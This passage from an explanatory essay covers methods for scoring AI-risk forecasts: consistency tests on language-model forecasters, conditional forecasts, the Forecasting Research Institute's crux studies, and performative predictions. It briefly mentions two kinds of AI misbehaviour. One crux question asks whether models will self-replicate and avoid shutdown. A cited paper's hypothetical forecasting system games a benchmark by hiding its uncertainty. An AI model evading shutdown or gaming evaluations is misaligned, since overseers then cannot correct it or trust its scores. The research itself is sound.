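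They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market that posts the model's answers as prices and pays by the log score. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, and they count anything at least that large as a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the log score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. The catastrophe forecasts of 6% and 4% give a profit of only 0.002 and would pass. The tolerance makes sense for models whose answers vary slightly between runs, but it can miss real contradictions about small risks.

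On questions that had already resolved, models that contradicted themselves less had better Brier scores. The correlation between contradictions and Brier scores across models was above 0.9 for some consistency rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but other rules were of little use for predicting accuracy. The researchers excluded models that did worse than answering 50% every time. They also built a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, to compare models before the outcomes are known.

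The correlation does not mean that removing contradictions makes a forecaster more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers by asking it related questions and trading its own forecasts against one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency rules used in the adjustment, but not on other consistency rules, and they were no more accurate.

Training a model to forecast well seems to make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, rewarding it for correct answers and sensible probabilities. On questions about events as late as 2028, its consistency improved by 44% on the guaranteed-profit measure and by 19% on a second measure based on standard deviations. Consistency may therefore be a by-product of forecasting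 skill. If so, it will be a worse guide to that skill once developers start training models to pass the consistency checks.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) present a broader test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They calculate the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee against a whole set of forecasts. For the 6% and 4% catastrophe forecasts, it is one cent. This profit also measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, since changing each by one percentage point, to 5%, removes the contradiction.

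Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the recent price history of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each of 14 overlapping questions in a separate session and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.91).

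They then asked for the return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77 cents respectively, more than three times GPT-OSS-120B's figure for the next day, but it did not grow as the date moved further out. The ten-year forecasts can't be scored in the ordinary way until 2035.

The result also depended on how the researchers asked. When the user added a gut estimate of about 70%, the guaranteed profit rose about tenfold. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. Survey respondents usually see the 2030, 2050 and 2100 versions of a question side by side, so they can easily make their answers agree.

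Both groups in the XPT passed this test. Their median probabilities of an AI catastrophe rose with each later deadline, and at every deadline they gave extinction a lower chance than catastrophe. But the groups' estimates were so far apart that at least one group was badly wrong, and checking for contradictions can't show which one.

A reckless forecaster can benefit from being consistent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that forecasts American politics from 2023, when the next presidential election looks like a coin toss. The system could pick one winner and make every other forecast fit that choice. Half the time it would get excellent scores, which gives it a much better chance of topping a benchmark than if it reported its uncertainty. Its forecasts would also be perfectly coherent. Similarly, a bettor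 would find no contradictions to exploit in the forecasts of a person who gives AI extinction a 0% chance by every date, or of a person who gives it 100%.

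## Conditional forecasts and early indicators

People who disagree about AI risk by 2100 often also disagree about what will happen by 2030, which they can check much sooner. If a worried forecaster expects AI to show a dangerous ability by 2030 and a skeptic doesn't, the result will favor one of them. Its implications for 2100 depend on each person's conditional forecast, the probability they give one event if another happens. LEAP's experts made two such forecasts when they estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress.

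### Scoring a forecast only if its condition comes true

If the condition of a conditional forecast comes true, the grader applies an ordinary proper scoring rule. If it doesn't, the forecast gets no score, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match doesn't take place. Suppose a forecaster gives the condition probability c, and gives the event probability p if the condition comes true. If they report r, their expected Brier penalty is c × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]. The report doesn't change c, so the expected penalty is smallest when r equals p, and the rule is proper.

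Most conditional forecasts never get a score under this rule. An organizer who asks about ten conditions with a 10% chance each will score one answer on average. A low c also weakens the incentive for honesty. If the condition has a 4% chance, the expected penalty for misreporting is a twenty-fifth of what it would be on an ordinary question.

A forecast of the condition resolves early, and a grader can combine its score with that of the conditional forecast later. If a forecaster gives the condition a probability c, and the event a probability p given the condition, the probability of both is c × p, so the log score if both happen is ln c + ln p. If the condition resolves in 2030 and the event is a catastrophe by 2100, the grader can score the first forecast in 2030 but may have to wait another 70 years to score the second.

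### Two forecasters and one early test

Suppose two people forecast whether AI will show a dangerous ability by 2030 and whether it will cause a catastrophe by 2100:

| | Worried forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI shows the ability | 25% | 4% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 35% | 0.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 15% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

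Each overall chance has to be the weighted average of the two conditional chances above it. For the worried forecaster, 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% is 20%. For the skeptic, 0.04 × 0.6% + 0.96 × 0.1% is 0.12%. If a forecaster's overall chance didn't equal this average, a bettor could make a Dutch book against that forecaster.

The log score can measure how much each person expects to learn from the test. Someone who honestly forecasts a 20% chance of catastrophe expects a log score of −0.5004. If they could see the test result first and then answer 35% or 15%, they would expect −0.4789, an improvement of 0.0215. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve their expected score by 0.5004, so the test provides 4.3% of the improvement that certainty would. The skeptic, at 0.12%, expects an improvement of only 0.0002 because they have little uncertainty left to remove, but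 that is still 2.3% of the improvement they would expect from certainty.

If AI shows the ability, the likelihood ratio favors the worried forecaster by about 6 to 1 (25 to 4), which is decent evidence that this forecaster understood AI progress better. But the two forecasters now put the probability of catastrophe at 35% and 0.6%, so the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 34. The skeptic can admit to having misjudged the ability and still think that it rarely leads to catastrophe, because the test didn't measure how often it does. If AI does not show the ability, the ratio favors the skeptic by only 1.28 to 1, and the gap shrinks to 15 points.

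Each forecaster also expects the other's forecast to move closer to their own. The skeptic thinks a positive result is unlikely, so they expect the worried forecaster's 20% to fall to 15.8% on average. The worried forecaster expects the skeptic's 0.12% to rise to 0.225%.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find real questions of this kind through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, as does a 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers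 and generalists who knew the subject. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on a forum and in about 35 video calls, where moderators asked them to summarize each other's views. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, not the skeptics' arguments. In a survey afterward, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

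The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned 33 of them into questions resolving by 2030. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. They estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, and discarded 13 answers (2%) as contradictory.

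Adding up the median probabilities suggests that the skeptics expected about four of the 33 events to happen and the concerned group about eight. If either estimate is right, about three-quarters or more of the forecasts conditional on an event happening will never be scored. The number of events that have happened by 2030 will be a useful test of the two groups, although the events are not independent.

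### How little the cruxes explained

Rosenberg and colleagues rated each question in two ways. "Value of information" is the expected improvement in log score calculated in the example above, which they also express as a share of the improvement that perfect knowledge would give. "Value of discrimination" is how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people on average. They define disagreement by how much each person's log score would improve by adopting the other's view if the other were right.

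The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate it with two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, whose result was the median among all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant:

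| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if an evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combine Yael's and Blake's chances of a yes into one figure of 22% and calculate that the gap between the two people will shrink on average from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. They get 21.48 by applying the percentage from their log-score measure to the gap in points, whereas averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7. If the reader uses Yael's 31.5% instead of 22%, the average gap doesn't shrink at all, and with Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. The two would converge mainly because Yael would worry less if the evaluators found nothing.

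Other popular indicators did worse. Six questions were uninformative to the median member of both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. The most informative question for each group was about its own peers. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The question about researchers was uninformative to the median skeptic, and learning the answer would on average move the two groups' forecasts further apart.

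Each participant's own best question was worth more, at 5.3% of the value of perfect knowledge for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. These figures are probably too high, since choosing the largest of more than 30 rough estimates tends to select overestimates.

A crux is unlikely to raise a low estimate by a large factor. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%. The groups also expect trouble at different times, and a question that resolves in 2030 can't do much to settle a disagreement about the centuries after it. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When asked about several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the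 groups gave similar totals, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect a broader difference in worldview, because the concerned group put more weight on arguments with several logical steps and the skeptics put more on the slow pace of past change. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study commented that the difference is a general one only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects, and that otherwise it might be special pleading about AI.

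The conditional forecasts were unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if two escalating AI disasters occurred by 2030. On a version of the question that they studied for about an hour, their median was 17%, which was lower than their estimate without any disaster. Individual answers to the second version ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but some lowered them that spring because policymakers were paying more attention.

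### A crux that AI has already met

One of the 33 questions was whether, by 2030, AI would provide the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's solution of September 2026 appears to meet this condition, though a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides whether it does. The median skeptic had given this outcome a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the result favors the skeptics by two to one.

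By the participants' own estimates, AI solving a major open mathematics problem should hardly change either group's view of existential risk, so it is nearly uninformative as a crux, even though mathematicians may regard it as one of the most surprising events in their field's history. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it did not. The skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%, respectively.

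The question about self-replicating AI can stay open until the end of 2030, and its answer will depend on the details of the criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post argued that one criterion was much harder than the rest for models built to run on specialized hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

### Finding better early questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the same institute's attempt to find better indicators through hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewers asked each person which events, at dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, would most change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The answers form a tree in which each event multiplies the probability of the final outcome by some factor. In an illustration with made-up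 numbers, learning that someone was vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they were exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5, bringing it to 1.75 times the original.

The interviews led to 75 questions. The researchers compared 13 of them with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting platforms, using estimates from eight superforecasters. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). The best of these was whether AI systems will restrict many people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Its value of information was 3.55% of the value of perfect knowledge, compared with 0.28% for the best platform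 question.

These figures measure how much eight people expect to learn, so they don't show that the indicators predict extinction well. If all eight misunderstand how AI could cause harm, they may rate a useless question highly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. That would test only whether the conditional forecasts are consistent, but it wouldn't require waiting until 2100.

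Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, evaluates early questions the way doctors evaluate medical tests. Sensitivity is the chance that the early event happens if the distant one will, and specificity is the chance that the early event does not happen if the distant one won't. In the two-forecaster example, the worried forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 8.75% chance of both the ability and a catastrophe, so the sensitivity is 44%. The specificity is 80%. The skeptic's forecasts imply a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 96%, so the two also disagree about how good the test is.

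A question can easily be perfect on one of the two measures and still be useless. For example, an organizer who wants to predict whether AI will have superhuman abilities in several decades could ask whether it will have them within a few years. A yes would settle the long-term question, but a no would provide little information. Tereick's less extreme example was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in 2025, and people still disagree about superhuman AI, so the medal was not a perfect proxy either.

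Tereick wants domain experts to write the questions, because they can think of possibilities others would miss, and skilled forecasters to supply the probabilities. To pay for conditional forecasts that nobody can check yet, he adapts a truth serum by Radanovic and Faltings. The organizer scores each person's forecast of the early event normally, then picks two other forecasters at random and compares their forecasts with that person's. The person pays a penalty if one of the two is closer on the early event but the other is closer on the conditional forecast.

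This scheme assumes that people who agree about the near future do so because they share information about the distant future. The XPT's participants agreed about much of the near future but not about extinction, so the scheme would penalize them more or less at random.

### Biological risk and a condition that arrived early

The institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, a condition that was met sooner than forecasters expected. If AI reached that level but companies safeguarded their models and the law required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material,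 the median fell to about 0.4%.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030. By the time the institute published the study in July 2025, testing had shown that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The experts' forecast of the condition can therefore already be judged badly wrong.

Their conditional forecast of 1.5% now applies, but nobody can score it soon. Each year without such an epidemic favors 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.012, so it would take about 250 such years to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. One epidemic would favor 1.5% by a factor of five.

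The experts also may not have had 2025 in mind. Someone who imagines AI passing the test in 2032 may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment and more capable freely available models, and give a higher risk for those reasons. A question could specify the year in which the condition comes true, but each added detail makes it less likely that the answer will be scored. An easier check is to ask the same experts for the current risk again. Unless they have learned something else since, those whose estimates don't move toward 1.5% were wrong about what would change their minds.

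### Why a conditional forecast need not show cause and effect

If the experts answered as though someone had imposed the safeguards and changed nothing else, their 0.4% implies that safeguards would cut the risk by almost three-quarters. An ordinary conditional forecast doesn't by itself imply this, because it also reflects the reasons the condition came true.

The COVID-19 study in the paper that introduced reciprocal scoring asked about deaths under policies such as a federal mask mandate. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a severe and a mild wave are equally likely, and that the government is much more likely to impose a mandate in a severe one:

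| Wave | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Chance of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400,000 | 350,000 | 80% |
| Mild | 200,000 | 180,000 | 10% |

The mandate saves lives whether or not the wave is severe. But if a mandate happens, the wave is probably severe, so the correct conditional forecast is about 331,000 deaths if there is a mandate and about 236,000 if there isn't. A reader who compared the two would conclude that the mandate kills 95,000 people. A proper conditional score rewards these forecasts, so better incentives for forecasters would not prevent this mistake.

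Rosenberg and colleagues say that most of their participants answered this way. A law restricting AI might lower the risk, but its passage might still raise a forecast because governments would be more likely to pass it after something alarming happened. One concerned participant lowered their estimate to about 25% assuming the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year, partly because humanity would have survived that year. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require causal links in their trees either. The strongest indicators are therefore signs to watch for, but they may be the wrong things to try to bring about or prevent.

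To estimate a policy's impact, an organizer can ask forecasters to assume that a coin toss decides whether the policy takes effect. A grader can score the answers only if a coin toss really decides, which is conceivable for a small program but not for a worldwide pause in AI development. Otherwise the organizer has to pay forecasters by a method that needs no outcome, such as reciprocal scoring.

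### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can also change the event it is about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policymakers who order social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above 50%. In a simplified version, distancing always keeps cases low, and cases always rise without it. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no published forecast can be correct.

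A forecaster can solve this problem by making two conditional forecasts: few cases with distancing, and many without. Both are true whatever policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general only if the response in the condition is the sole way the forecast affects the outcome, and nothing else influences both. Published estimates of AI risk probably affect investors, researchers and voters as well as governments, so a condition about government policy alone would not be enough.

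Scoring these conditional forecasts is harder because the forecaster can influence which of them the grader will score. Suppose someone believes that a major AI accident has a 30% chance if the government restricts AI and a 95% chance if it doesn't, and the government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If they forecast honestly, the government restricts AI, and their expected Brier penalty is 0.21 because an event with a 30% chance is hard to predict. If they instead claim that an accident is 97% likely under restrictions, the government doesn't restrict AI. The grader then scores only their honest 95% forecast, for an expected penalty of about 0.05. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail when forecasts can influence outcomes.

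The first of their two remedies is to pay the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. If the forecaster in the example earns one minus the Brier penalty, plus 1 when there is no accident, they earn 1.49 on average for an honest forecast and 1.00 for the lie. This works when the forecaster and the decision maker agree on what counts as a good result, and when the payment for accuracy is too small to outweigh the payment for a good result.

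The second remedy is to estimate directly how far the forecast was from the event's true probability, including the forecast's own influence on it. This takes at least two independent outcomes, because the squared error contains the square of the true probability, which can't be estimated without bias from a single yes-or-no outcome. Traffic forecasts can be checked against new outcomes every day, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 has only one.

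Even with conditional forecasts, people whose warnings succeed can score worse than skeptics. Suppose one forecaster says that a catastrophe has a 20% chance without new safeguards and a 1% chance with them, while a skeptic says 0.1% either way. The government adopts the safeguards and nothing happens. The grader can score only the forecasts that assumed safeguards, which slightly favor the skeptic, who gave a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe compared with the first forecaster's 99%. The 20% forecast that prompted the government to act is never scored. For smaller harms, a grader could look at countries or companies that ignored the warning, after allowing for other differences, but for human extinction there is no second world to compare.
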